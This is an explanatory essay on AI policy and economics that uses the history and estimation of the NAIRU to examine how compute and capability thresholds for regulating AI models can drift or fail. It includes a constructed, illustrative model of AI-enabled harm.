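# Estimating a Danger Threshold That Drifts: Lessons from the NAIRU for AI Capability Limits

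## Background: unemployment, inflation and AI capability thresholds

The NAIRU, or non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment, is the unemployment rate at which inflation neither rises nor falls. Economists can't observe it directly, so they infer it from what inflation does when unemployment is high or low. Central banks use the estimate to judge how far they can let unemployment fall. Lawmakers and AI developers now use a similar kind of threshold, an amount of computing or a level of ability above which they expect an AI model to need extra precautions. In both fields, the threshold has sometimes stopped matching the danger it was meant to indicate.

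In the United States this happened in the mid-1990s. *The Time-Varying NAIRU and its Implications for Economic Policy* (Gordon, 1997) recalls that for many years economists could reasonably put the NAIRU at 6.0 percent. Inflation had picked up substantially in 1988–89, while unemployment was below that level. So in early 1994, when the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) expected unemployment to fall below 6 percent again, it raised short-term interest rates sharply. Unemployment averaged well below 6 percent for most of 1995 and early 1996, but inflation did not speed up.

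State laws in California and New York set a threshold for AI models at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training, and the European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*. Yet most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Other leading models may well be above that threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associates them with roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

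The 6 percent unemployment threshold looks too cautious, because unemployment fell below it without the expected rise in inflation. The 10²⁶ threshold for AI models looks too lax, at least if it is meant to catch the most capable models, because capable models stay under it.

### Unemployment, inflation and the Phillips curve

The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that does not have a job. The labour force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. Inflation is the rate at which prices in general go up, usually over a year. High inflation is different from rising inflation. If prices go up by 5 percent every year, inflation is high but stable; if they go up by 2 percent one year, 3 percent the next and 4 percent the year after, inflation is rising. The NAIRU concerns only whether inflation is rising or falling, not whether it is high.

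In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a study of almost a century of British records showing that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. The usual explanation is that employers who cannot find workers bid up wages, then raise prices to cover the cost. Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow plotted American unemployment against inflation and, according to Gordon, coined the name "Phillips curve" at a conference in 1959. The name now refers to any short-run relation in which lower unemployment goes with higher or rising inflation.

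Many readers of the Phillips curve believed that a government could lower unemployment by accepting a single rise in inflation, from one stable rate to another. *Edmund Phelps's Contributions to Macroeconomics* (2006), written by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences for that year's economics prize, describes this as the thinking of the time. Humphrey (1986), in a history of the curve, noted that the relation began to break down as soon as policymakers tried to exploit it, and economists turned to expectations to explain why.

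### Where the NAIRU came from

Expected inflation is the rate at which people think prices will rise. It matters because firms and workers set prices and wages in advance, so wages already reflect a forecast of inflation.

In *The Role of Monetary Policy* (1968), a lecture given in December 1967, Milton Friedman argued that a central bank cannot keep unemployment low by accepting a fixed, higher rate of inflation. Suppose prices have been stable, everyone expects them to stay stable, and the bank wants 3 percent unemployment although the economy would settle at a higher rate. The bank lets the money supply grow faster. People spend more, firms produce more, and unemployed workers accept jobs at wages that seem good because they still expect stable prices. Prices then rise faster than wages, which makes labour cheaper for firms and encourages hiring. But employees notice that their pay buys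 less and ask for more. As wages catch up, unemployment returns to its original rate, which Friedman called the "natural rate". To hold unemployment at 3 percent, the bank has to keep raising inflation above what people have come to expect.

Friedman tentatively estimated that the initial effects of unexpectedly higher inflation would last two to five years and that full adjustment would take a couple of decades. A government could therefore push unemployment below the threshold and see mostly the benefits for some time.

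Edmund Phelps (1967), in *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time*, had reached much the same conclusion a few months earlier with a formal model. In his model, the whole Phillips curve shifts upward one for one with expected inflation, so if people expect two points more inflation, inflation is two points higher at any given unemployment rate. Actual inflation matches expected inflation at only one unemployment rate, where expectations therefore stay constant. Holding unemployment below that rate forever would end in hyperinflation, and holding it above would waste resources.

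Economists usually credit Friedman and Phelps jointly with the idea that expectations shift the Phillips curve, but *The historical place of the 'Friedman-Phelps' expectations critique* disputes this. It argues that the idea was already commonplace by the late 1960s, and that Friedman's opponents should instead have contested the existence of a natural rate. The distinction matters because one can accept that expectations shift the curve and still doubt that there is a particular unemployment rate at which inflation starts to climb.

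Friedman expected the natural rate of unemployment to change from time to time, and he warned that economists had no accurate way to estimate it. He listed things that raised it in the United States, including minimum wages and strong labour unions, and things that would lower it, such as better information about vacancies. The idea that the threshold moves was therefore part of the original concept, not an excuse that economists invented in the 1990s.

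The term NAIRU derives directly from the "noninflationary rate of unemployment", or NIRU, which Modigliani and Papademos (1975), in *Targets for Monetary Policy in the Coming Year*, defined as a rate above which inflation can be expected to decline, unless it is already low. They plotted unemployment in each year from 1953 to 1974 against the change in inflation, after adjusting unemployment for the changing make-up of the labour force. Inflation fell in seven of the eight years when adjusted unemployment was above 5 percent, and rose in seven of the nine years when it was 4.3 percent or less. The few years in between showed no clear pattern, and there they drew a shaded band instead of a line. The band represented both their uncertainty about where the NIRU was and their view that no single unemployment rate is likely to separate rising from falling inflation. Converted into the official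 unemployment rate, their estimate was somewhat over 5.5 percent.

Ball and Mankiw (2002), in *The NAIRU in Theory and Practice*, follow what is now common usage in treating the NAIRU as approximately a synonym for the natural rate of unemployment. They argue that if lower unemployment raises inflation in the short run and higher unemployment reduces it, some rate in between must keep it steady. They add that inflation also moves for reasons that have little to do with the labour market, such as an oil embargo or a swing in the exchange rate. Economists distinguish these supply shocks from changes in the NAIRU mainly by how long they last, a distinction that Ball and Mankiw admit is somewhat arbitrary. They also note that the concept depends on the monetary system. Under the gold standard of the early twentieth century, people had reason to expect roughly zero inflation, so the natural rate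 would be associated with stable prices rather than stable inflation.

### Computing, capability and safeguards

A developer trains an AI model by running a large body of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications performed by a computer chip. FLOP here refers to the total number of operations, not the number per second. The figure 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, or ten times 10²⁵.

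Capability means what a trained model can do, for instance write software, find a security flaw or talk a beginner through a laboratory procedure. More compute generally produces more capability, and algorithmic efficiency improves as researchers find better methods and better data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates these efficiency gains both as less compute for the same capability and as more capability for the same compute. The pace is uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the power to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years at the slow end of that range, and in under seven months at the fast end.

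Safeguards are the precautions a developer takes with a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting who may use it, and protecting its files from theft. They cost money and make the model less useful to honest customers, so somebody has to decide which models need them, and thresholds are used to make that decision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple rule under which whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity receives more scrutiny.

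A compute threshold is based on the amount of compute used to train a model, while a capability threshold is based on what the model can do, such as give a novice substantial help towards making a weapon. A developer commits to stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has that capability. Compute is much easier to use because developers can estimate it before training starts and the methods for counting it are fairly well established, whereas capabilities can be tested only once a model exists. But Bommasani and colleagues point out that compute predicts risk poorly, in part because it ignores how people distribute and use the model. They would use it at most as an easily applied first filter. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) similarly suggests that compute should "set a floor, not a ceiling". Under this approach, a large training run is enough to bring a model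 under stricter rules, but a small one does not exempt it.

Bommasani and colleagues also concede that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides them at a single point. Modigliani and Papademos drew a shaded band for much the same reason. A statute can hardly define a limit as a shaded band, so legal limits look more precise than the knowledge they are based on.

### From compute to capability to harm

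A limit on training compute protects people only if two links hold. Compute has to indicate capability, and capability has to indicate harm.

Better algorithms weaken the first link, and so do other methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways to make a model more capable without using more of the training compute that current thresholds count. A developer can let the model do more computation while it answers, or train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). It can also train an existing model a little further for some purpose (fine-tuning), which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute.

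The second link shifts for other reasons. The same ability does more damage when anyone can download the model, and less when defenders use it to repair their systems first. The damage a model adds also depends a good deal on what people could already do without it. If a textbook or search engine gives a would-be attacker the same help, the model's marginal risk (the harm it adds beyond existing tools) is small, even if its test scores are high.

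A compute threshold can therefore fail at either link, while a capability threshold can fail only at the second. For example, a more efficient training method reduces the compute needed to train a dangerous model without changing how capable a model must be to be dangerous.

Unemployment is in this respect more like compute than like capability. It is easy to count, and economists have long read it as a stand-in for something harder to see, how far employers' demand for workers exceeds the supply. That relation drifts too. When groups with high unemployment, such as the young, make up more of the labour force, the same pressure on wages goes with a higher unemployment rate, and this is why Modigliani and Papademos adjusted their figures. The step from wage pressure to inflation then depends on expectations and supply shocks. (The direction is reversed, of course: the economic danger lies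 below the threshold and the AI danger above it.)

The comparison is weakest at the last step. Statistical agencies publish inflation figures every month. Modigliani and Papademos had only 22 yearly observations, but these included years on both sides of the threshold, and in most of them inflation moved as predicted. Catastrophic harm from AI is rare and, depending on what counts, may never have occurred. A forum post by ptd (2026), *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, calls the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, at roughly $3–6 billion, and compares that with $700 billion for the worst nuclear disaster. This is one writer's ranking, but it is enough reason not to state flatly that large harm has never happened.

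There is also no record of AI harms comparable to a price index. The international monitor that Bommasani and colleagues describe draws mostly on press reports, and they note that compliance can be low even where the law requires reporting, as with reactions to vaccines. Even with perfect records, an AI regulator would learn far less from a year without a catastrophe than an economist learns from a year of steady inflation at low unemployment. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5 percent each year, there would still be about a 60 percent chance of going ten years without one.

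### A moved threshold or a mistaken one

If an indicator passes the supposed danger level and the harm does not follow, there are two possible explanations, leaving aside luck and temporary shocks. The threshold may have moved. For example, the NAIRU may have dropped from 6 percent to 5, in which case inflation still responds to unemployment and would start rising if unemployment fell to 4 percent. Or there may never have been a threshold, because inflation does not respond to unemployment at all, or does so only through something else. In that case, no unemployment rate, however low, would by itself make inflation rise.

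They differ in the slope, which is how strongly the outcome responds to the indicator. Ball and Mankiw assume a slope when they argue that a NAIRU must exist. Without one, there is no level to find. The slope may also have existed in one period and faded in the next. Economists call a lasting change in the level or slope of a relation a structural break, and they often have to estimate its date as well as its size.

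AI researchers are already divided along this line, though they rarely describe it this way. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no consensus on compute thresholds: some researchers favour them if governments implement them well, others reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would keep them only alongside more direct measures of risk. Anthropic's position draws on both sides. According to 凤凰网, it wants to lower the limit for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, which treats the threshold as having moved. Anthropic also says that regulators should look at what models can do as well as compute, which is closer to admitting that compute was the wrong thing to measure.

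Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to prepare both for a threshold that has moved and for one that was mistaken, by providing ways to update its value and to replace its metric. A regulator with both powers still has to choose between them. A new estimate restores the protection if the threshold has moved. But if the threshold was mistaken, each new estimate will fail like the last, and the rule will keep burdening some developers for no good reason while missing others who are dangerous.

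## Theory: a moved threshold and a mistaken one

One equation covers both a threshold that has moved and a threshold that never existed. Ball and Mankiw write it as

inflation = expected inflation − a(U − U*) + v

where U is the unemployment rate, U* is the NAIRU and v is a supply shock, such as a rise in oil prices. The slope, a, is the amount by which inflation falls when unemployment is one point higher. If people simply expect last year's inflation to continue, the equation becomes

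change in inflation = −a(U − U*) + v

Ball and Mankiw estimate a at 0.63 for the United States from 1960 to 2000. With no shock, inflation therefore rises by 0.63 points in a year when unemployment is one point below U*.

Suppose economists estimate U* at 6 percent, unemployment drops to 5 percent, and inflation doesn't change. Something in the equation must differ from what they thought, and there are four main candidates.

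### Four ways an old threshold can fail

U* may have fallen to 5 percent while the slope stayed the same.

Or U* may still be 6 percent, with a favourable shock hiding the effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *A Changing Natural Rate of Unemployment* (2006), Gordon attributed much of the good inflation record of the mid-1990s to low prices for energy, medical care, computers and commodities. We can test such an explanation by waiting for the shock to end. Ball and Mankiw note that energy prices went back up after 1998 and no new favourable shocks arrived, yet inflation did not accelerate through 2000. By then most economists agreed that U* had fallen. The explanation is also a little too easy to give because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, some prices always rise more slowly than the average, and any of them can be called a favourable shock.

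If the slope is zero, the term containing U* drops out of the equation, and inflation depends only on expectations and shocks. If the slope is small but positive, U* exists but is hard to find, since inflation barely reacts when unemployment crosses it. Blanchard (2017), in *Should We Get Rid of the Natural Rate Hypothesis?*, reports that the estimated slope has become smaller and less precise since the mid-1990s, for reasons that are still largely unexplained. Some researchers think it has reached zero, at least over some range of unemployment. Blanchard doubts this and interprets the wage evidence as showing a weaker but still positive effect.

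Finally, U* may have fallen because unemployment fell. Economists call this hysteresis, a term from physics for an object's failure to return to its original state after a force stops acting on it.

All four explanations fit the same past data but imply different forecasts. The table uses the slope of 0.63 and, for hysteresis, a U* that moves 80 percent of the way toward actual unemployment each year.

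| Why inflation is steady at 5 percent unemployment | If unemployment stays at 5 percent | If unemployment falls to 4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| U* has fallen to 5 percent | Inflation stays steady | Inflation rises 0.63 points a year |
| U* is still 6 percent, but a shock holds inflation down | Inflation rises 0.63 points a year once the shock ends | Inflation rises 1.26 points a year once the shock ends |
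| The slope is zero | Inflation stays steady | Inflation stays steady |
| U* has followed unemployment to 5 percent | Inflation stays steady | Inflation rises about 0.8 points in total, then levels off |

A central bank could distinguish these cases by letting unemployment fall to 4 percent and waiting a few years, but it will avoid that experiment if it believes in the threshold.

### Hysteresis

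The idea of hysteresis gained ground in the 1980s because of unemployment in Western Europe. British unemployment never went above 3.3 percent between 1945 and 1970, but by the mid-1980s it was about 12 percent. If U* had stayed low, inflation should have fallen fast. It did not, and in Britain it rose slightly between 1984 and 1985. *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem* (Blanchard and Summers, 1986) cites estimates that the unemployment rate consistent with steady inflation rose between the late 1960s and the early 1980s from 2.4 to 9.2 percent in Britain, from 1.3 to 6.2 percent in Germany, and from 2.2 to 6.9 percent in France.

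They looked for outside causes large enough to explain this and found none. In Britain, unemployment benefits showed no clear trend relative to earnings, and the mismatch between the jobs on offer and the people looking for work had not grown. Productivity growth had slowed and taxes on employment had risen, but they saw no standard reason why such changes should keep unemployment high for a decade.

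Their own explanation depends on who sets wages. Workers with jobs, the insiders, bargain for pay that keeps their own jobs safe, and the unemployed have no say. When a recession destroys jobs, the group of insiders shrinks. As demand recovers, the remaining insiders bargain for higher pay, when lower pay would have let firms hire the others back. Unemployment stays high, and since the unemployed do little to hold wages down, inflation stops falling.

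Blanchard now regards that argument as too strong. Workers with jobs know they might lose them, and employers can always threaten to hire someone else, so unemployment does restrain wages to some extent. He is more persuaded that long unemployment makes people less employable or leads them to give up looking. In American data from 1994 to 2016, people out of work for less than 27 weeks had a 28 percent chance of having a job the next month, against 14 percent for people out of work longer. This gap could arise because employers hire the best candidates first. But a study that Blanchard cites found that the two groups had been about equally likely to have a job two years earlier, which suggests that the time out of work itself causes part of the gap.

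Showing that U* moved is easier than showing that unemployment moved it. Blanchard and Summers concede that it is hard to tell from unemployment figures alone whether a few bad years or something else caused the new higher level. Blanchard later studied recessions whose origin is known because central banks caused them deliberately to lower inflation. He found 22 in advanced economies over about fifty years. Several years afterwards, unemployment was on average 1 to 3 percentage points higher than before, depending on the years he compared, and inflation was changing little, so U* had probably risen. However, most of these recessions happened in the early 1980s and may share some other cause. In the comparison least favourable to hysteresis, unemployment was higher after only 15 of the 22.

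Stockhammer and Calvert Jump (2022), in *An Estimation of Unemployment Hysteresis*, put a number on the effect for the EU15, the fifteen countries that made up the European Union before 2004. Leaving out drift and random changes, their equation for U* is

next year's U* = this year's U* + α(U − U*)

Unemployment has no effect on U* if α is zero, and U* fully catches up with unemployment within a year if α is one. The average estimate for 1960 to 2016 is 0.8, so an extra point of unemployment above U* raises U* by 0.8 points a year later. If U* starts at 5 percent and unemployment rises from 5 to 7 percent and stays there, U* reaches 6.6 percent after one year and 6.9 percent after two. With the American slope of 0.63, used here for illustration, inflation falls by about 1.6 points in total and then stops falling, even though unemployment is still at 7 percent.

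The figure of 0.8 is rough. Five of the fifteen national estimates are above one, which Stockhammer and Calvert Jump attribute to sampling error, and the effect is statistically significant in only 60 percent of the countries. The estimate for Spain is unusually low, although unemployment there has been high for decades and one might expect a large effect. Their method also needs a Phillips curve to estimate α, because it uses the response of wages to tell U* apart from temporary unemployment. The evidence for this kind of hysteresis therefore depends on the Phillips curve having a nonzero slope, so someone who thinks the slope is zero cannot use that evidence to explain why the threshold failed.

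Blanchard separates Friedman's original idea into two hypotheses: the independence hypothesis, that monetary policy does not affect the natural rate, and the accelerationist hypothesis, that holding unemployment below that rate makes inflation keep rising. Hysteresis contradicts the first but is compatible with the second, which is why the Congressional Research Service treats it more as a complement to the natural rate than as a rival.

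### The case against the NAIRU

James K. Galbraith wrote *The Surrender of Economic Policy* (1996) while economists were still waiting for the inflation they had expected in the mid-1990s. The natural rate might have fallen, the inflation might have been delayed, or the theory might have been wrong. Galbraith thought the theory was wrong. He argued that pay, which makes up about two-thirds of costs, was flat, so what inflation there was came from profits, commodity prices and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate rises. By his count, wages had led only one acceleration of inflation since 1960, the one after the 1972 election. He thought unemployment was low before some bursts of inflation and high before others because the shocks that caused them had little to do with the labour market.

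Galbraith (1997), in *Time to Ditch the NAIRU*, extended this into a four-part case. He argued that the theory behind the natural rate is not compelling, that the evidence that inflation accelerates when unemployment falls below it is weak, that economists have not agreed on how to estimate it, and that using it to guide policy has large social costs and negligible benefits. His alternative account of wages amounts to saying that a is zero. As the Levy Economics Institute summarises it, the economy has a structure of jobs rather than a single labour market, so there is no reason to link any particular unemployment rate with rising wages.

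Galbraith's point about oil and commodities does not establish this by itself. The equation already contains a shock term, and inflation can still respond to unemployment even when oil makes it jump. He would need to show that the response disappears after controlling for the shocks. Flat pay at 5.8 percent unemployment is also ambiguous, because a lower U* would produce it too.

Another complaint is that a threshold allowed to move can be made to fit almost any evidence. Robert Solow, quoted by Stockhammer and Calvert Jump, said that a natural rate that "hops around from one triennium to another" under unspecified influences is not natural at all. The Congressional Research Service notes that a constant natural rate doesn't fit the data, since inflation rose in the late 1970s when unemployment was above estimates of that rate and fell in the late 1990s when unemployment was below them. Letting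 the rate change removes both contradictions, but economists have not managed to predict the changes, which leaves the theory open to the charge of "post hoc rationalization". The Service concludes that there is no straightforward way to test whether no natural rate exists or one exists but moves unpredictably.

Simple algebra shows how serious this is. Ball and Mankiw rearrange their equation to

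U* + v/a = U + (change in inflation)/a

For any assumed slope, the right-hand side can be calculated directly from the data. If nothing limits how U* can move, one can set v to zero and choose a U* for each year that makes the equation hold exactly. This would work even if random numbers replaced the inflation data. Economists prevent it by requiring U* to change smoothly, but the Congressional Research Service notes, in discussing Gordon's estimates, that this smoothness comes from the method, not the data.

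The same algebra does give one warning sign. An unexplained one-point change in inflation implies a 1.6-point shift in U* when the slope is 0.63, but a 10-point shift when the slope is 0.1. If U* has to jump by more than any change in the labour market could produce, the slope has probably become too weak for the threshold to be useful.

### What the defence has to show

Ball and Mankiw reply that a shifting curve does not disprove a tradeoff. The United States has more consumption and more investment than India, but each country must still choose between them at any given time. Ball and Mankiw call it "pure sophistry" to conclude otherwise. In their view, anyone who accepts that a short-run tradeoff exists has already accepted the NAIRU.

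The economist Simon Wren-Lewis makes a similar case on his blog, Mainly Macro. Unemployment is an imperfect measure of slack in the economy, and its effect on inflation is hard to measure, but that doesn't mean there is no effect. If there were none, he asks, why not push unemployment below 4 percent? Joseph Stiglitz, then chairman of the President's Council of Economic Advisers, asked much the same question in a 1997 debate summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *Time to Discard the NAIRU Jacket?*. Galbraith can accept the question's premise, because he thinks governments should push unemployment that low. Evidence that inflation responds to unemployment is a stronger argument against him. Stiglitz attributed at least 20 percent of the variation in inflation to unemployment alone. Wren-Lewis points to 1980, when Britain and the United States changed policy, unemployment rose and inflation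 fell.

So the claim that some NAIRU exists at any moment is testable rather than true by definition, because it requires a to be above zero. Even if a is above zero, the equation might put U* at a level that unemployment never reaches, such as 1 percent. The slope may also differ across ranges of unemployment. The Congressional Research Service describes work by Barnes and Olivei, who found that unemployment had a much larger effect on inflation when it was outside a range of 4 to 7.5 percent. If unemployment had no effect within such a range, there would be a band instead of a single threshold, much like the shaded area that Modigliani and Papademos drew.

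Whether such a threshold exists also depends on how people form expectations. Suppose they expect 2 percent inflation whatever happened last year. With a slope of 0.63, unemployment one point below U* then gives inflation of 2.63 percent, year after year. Inflation is higher but not rising, even though the slope is positive, so no unemployment rate separates rising inflation from falling inflation. When commenters on Wren-Lewis's post pressed him on this, he answered that people probably trust the central bank to meet its target, and that the relation would not hold if inflation stayed away from the target for long.

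The data had moved in the commenters' direction. Blanchard reports that the estimated coefficient for how much one year's inflation carried over into the next rose from 0.34 in 1970 to 1.0 in 1978, but was close to zero by 2017. He considers whether people came to trust the central bank, as Wren-Lewis suggests, or stopped noticing inflation because it was so low. In surveys from 1996 to 2016, professional forecasters raised their expectations by about half a point for each point of core inflation, which leaves out food and energy. Consumers showed no clear response to core inflation, but they did respond when overall inflation departed from it, as happens when petrol prices jump. Blanchard takes this as a sign that consumers now ignore inflation unless something conspicuous happens. If so, there may be a real threshold at the level of inflation people start to notice, rather than at a level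 of unemployment.

He concludes that the evidence against the natural rate hypothesis is "suggestive but not conclusive" and advises central banks to keep the hypothesis as their starting assumption while giving some weight to the alternatives. Federal Reserve officials seem to have gone further, at least in public. By 2019–2020 they had almost stopped referring to the natural rate, according to *Does the Fed Still Believe in the NAIRU?*.

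### A constructed model of AI harm

The same reasoning applies to AI if one writes down how capability leads to harm. The following is a constructed model with invented numbers, not an estimate of real risk:

yearly harm = N · D · (1 − d) · p0 · exp(bK)

N is the number of attempts to cause harm each year, D is the damage from each success, and d is the share of attempts that defences block. K is the capability of the AI models that attackers can use, measured on some scale. p0 is the probability that an attempt that gets past the defences succeeds with existing tools and no help from AI (K = 0). The last term, exp(bK), is the factor by which AI raises that probability, so b corresponds to the slope of the Phillips curve. b reflects marginal risk because the comparison is with existing tools, and it is zero if AI models add nothing to those tools.

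Let L be the yearly harm that society is willing to tolerate. Setting harm equal to L and solving for K gives the threshold:

K* = (1/b) · ln[L / (N · D · (1 − d) · p0)]

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, each success costs $10 million, defences block nothing, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds without AI. Harm without AI is then $10 million a year. If 10 points of K triple the success rate, b is about 0.11. If society tolerates $90 million, nine times the original harm, K* is 20 points. Now let the number of attempts double. K* falls by ln(2)/b, or about 6.3 points, to 13.7. If instead the attempts stay at 1,000 and defences start to block half of them, K* rises by the same amount, to 26.3. In neither case has anything changed about the AI models. (The formula fails at high values of K, because a success rate cannot exceed 100 percent; with these numbers it would do so at about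 63 points.)

K* also depends on how much harm society chooses to tolerate. If society decides to tolerate only half as much, K* drops by 6.3 points, even though attackers and defenders behave as before. By contrast, U*, the unemployment rate at which inflation is steady, does not depend on how much inflation voters will accept.

Nothing sudden happens at K* either. One point above it, harm is about $100 million instead of $90 million. The NAIRU is similar. The American Prospect reported in 1997 that, by Gordon's estimates, inflation would take eight years to double to around 6 percent if unemployment stayed one point below its equilibrium. In both cases, a small overshoot does limited damage but also leaves little evidence that the threshold has been crossed.

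Each way a NAIRU estimate can fail has a counterpart here. K* moves when N, D, d or L changes. A temporary lull in attacks works like a favourable supply shock. If b is zero, harm is $10 million a year at every level of capability, so there is no K*.

Luck matters more than it does for inflation, because the worst attacks are rare. With 10 attempts a year instead of 1,000 and the same success rates, the chance of five years without a success is 95 percent if b is zero, 64 percent if K is 20 and 25 percent if K is 30. At K = 30, five years without a success would therefore be less than four times as likely if capability made no difference as if it made attacks 27 times more likely to succeed. Such a run would be some evidence against a threshold, but hardly enough to abandon one.

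The counterpart of hysteresis is a K* that depends on earlier models. Suppose defenders adapt to each generation of models well enough to cancel its effect on attacks, but only by the time the next generation arrives. Harm then depends on how far the newest models are ahead of the previous generation. With the original numbers, harm stays below $90 million as long as each generation is less than 20 points ahead of the last. Limiting the level of capability would then be a mistake, but limiting the pace at which it rises would make sense. Friedman's argument has the same form, since in his account unemployment falls when inflation is higher than people expect, not simply when it is high. Real defenders may adapt less well, and attackers can also learn from earlier models.

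### What evidence a moved threshold needs

A regulator who can adjust N, D and d freely can explain away any number of quiet years, just as an economist can with an unrestricted U*. The failure of the old value is therefore not enough to show that the threshold has moved.

The outcome must still respond to the indicator. For AI, this means that attackers must succeed more often with a more capable model when defences stay the same. Uplift trials try to measure this effect by comparing people who have a model's help with people who do not. Ordinary records can mislead about the effect. Ball and Mankiw warn that a burst of productivity growth can lower inflation and unemployment together, which distorts the estimated slope, and successful prevention can hide a slope altogether.

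There must also be a cause that someone has measured separately from the outcome. "Defences must have improved, because nothing happened" is circular, because it treats the quiet years as both the thing to be explained and the evidence for the explanation. A count of repaired systems or blocked attacks would be independent evidence. The evidence should also differ from what rival explanations predict. Vacancies and unemployment both fell in the 1990s, and some economists inferred that employers and workers were finding each other more easily. Ball and Mankiw object that most other plausible explanations for a lower NAIRU predict the same pattern, so it does little to show which one is right.

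The cause then has to have the right timing, sign and size. If the NAIRU fell mainly after 1995, an ageing labour force cannot be the main reason, because that change was almost complete by then. In the AI model, more attackers cannot explain why a threshold turned out to be too low, because they lower K*. Size is the hardest requirement to meet. If capability has gone 20 points past the old K* and harm is still at the tolerated level, defences that blocked nothing before must now block about 89 percent of attempts. A developer who can show that defences block half of attempts has accounted for only 6.3 of the 20 points.

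Finally, the explanation should work in a second episode. Foreign trade, which many journalists in the 1990s credited with lowering the NAIRU, does not fit the 1970s. Firms facing competition from imports cannot easily raise prices, and imports grew from 11 to 15 percent of American output between 1990 and 2000. But Ball and Mankiw point out that imports had been growing for most of the period since the Second World War, with the largest increase in the 1970s, when the NAIRU rose. Productivity growth fits both decades better, since it slowed when the NAIRU rose in the 1970s and sped up when the NAIRU fell in the 1990s, although they consider the evidence too weak to be decisive. Likewise, an account of why one generation of AI models did less harm than expected should predict what happens with the next generation, or explain what happened with an earlier one, without a new set of assumptions.

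## Estimates from inflation and unemployment data

Before economists can explain why the NAIRU moved, they have to establish that it moved, when, and by how much. They usually start with inflation and unemployment data, which governments publish every month.

### A constant NAIRU

If U* stays the same from year to year, the equation for the change in inflation describes a straight line:

change in inflation = aU* − aU + v

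The constant is aU*, and the line falls by a for each extra point of unemployment. A regression fits this line to the data by minimizing the sum of squared errors. Ball and Mankiw ran this regression on yearly American data for 1960 to 2000, measuring inflation with consumer prices, and got 0.63 for a and 3.8 for the constant. The NAIRU is the unemployment rate at which the predicted change in inflation is zero, which is the constant divided by a. That gives 6.0 percent from the rounded figures and 6.1 percent from the exact ones.

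The calculation assumes that U* was the same for forty years and that supply shocks were uncorrelated with unemployment. The second assumption probably makes the slope look too small. An oil shock raises both inflation and unemployment, and Gordon points out that an equation that omits such shocks will understate how much unemployment holds inflation down. The textbook remedy is to find a variable that affects unemployment but is unrelated to the shocks, and to use only the part of unemployment that it explains. Ball and Mankiw note that economists rarely find one.

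*How Precise Are Estimates of the Natural Rate of Unemployment?* (Staiger, Stock and Watson, 1997) plots the change in inflation against the previous year's unemployment for 1955 to 1994. Lower unemployment clearly went with rising inflation over the whole range, but it can be hard to see where a line through such data crosses zero. Inflation rose after eight of the thirteen years with unemployment between 5 and 6 percent, and after three of the six years with unemployment between 6 and 7 percent. With so few years, the difference between those proportions is not meaningful. After twenty more years of data, economists still had much the same band that Modigliani and Papademos had shaded in 1975.

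### Letting the NAIRU move

To let U* change, Ball and Mankiw keep the slope at 0.63 and calculate, for each year,

U + (change in inflation)/0.63

If unemployment is 5 percent and inflation falls by 0.3 points, the result is 5 − 0.3/0.63, or about 4.5 percent. This figure still includes that year's supply shock. To remove the short-lived shocks, Ball and Mankiw draw a smooth trend through the yearly figures with a Hodrick-Prescott filter. The filter chooses the trend that minimises

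sum of (yearly figure − trend)² + λ × sum of (bend in the trend)²

where the bend is the difference between the trend's change in one year and its change in the next. The number λ sets the penalty for bending. With λ at zero, the trend passes through every yearly figure and treats each shock as a change in U*. With a very large λ, the trend is a straight line.

With λ at 1000, the estimated NAIRU climbs by 1.4 points between 1960 and 1979, from 5.4 to 6.8 percent, and is back down to 4.9 percent by 2000. With λ at 100, the more common choice for yearly data, the estimate varies more and also dips in the early 1960s. The filter's formula implies that if the true NAIRU followed a regular 35-year cycle, a λ of 1000 would show the swings at about half their real size. A λ of 100 does the same to a 20-year cycle. Ball and Mankiw call the choice of λ "largely arbitrary", but it also affects the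 timing of changes. Their estimate falls gradually over almost two decades, but they acknowledge that the NAIRU may have been fairly constant until the mid-1990s and then dropped sharply. The filter would show such a drop as gradual because it penalises bends.

Gordon builds the movement into the inflation equation itself. He explains each quarter's inflation by inflation over the previous six years, by the gap between unemployment and U*, and by measured supply shocks, including changes in the relative prices of imports, food and energy. A second equation describes the NAIRU:

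this quarter's U* = last quarter's U* + a random step

Economists model the NAIRU as a random walk. Its steps average zero, so the best forecast of next year's NAIRU is this year's. A computer then finds the path of the NAIRU that best accounts for inflation, given the typical size of the steps.

Gordon has to choose the standard deviation of the steps, just as Ball and Mankiw have to choose λ. If it is zero, the NAIRU is constant at 6.0 percent. If it is 0.4 percentage points per quarter, the NAIRU jumps up and down from quarter to quarter, which Gordon finds implausible for something that depends on the structure of the economy. He settles on 0.2, about the largest value that avoids these jumps. Because independent steps partly cancel, a standard deviation of 0.2 per quarter amounts to 0.4 over a year and about 1.3 over ten years.

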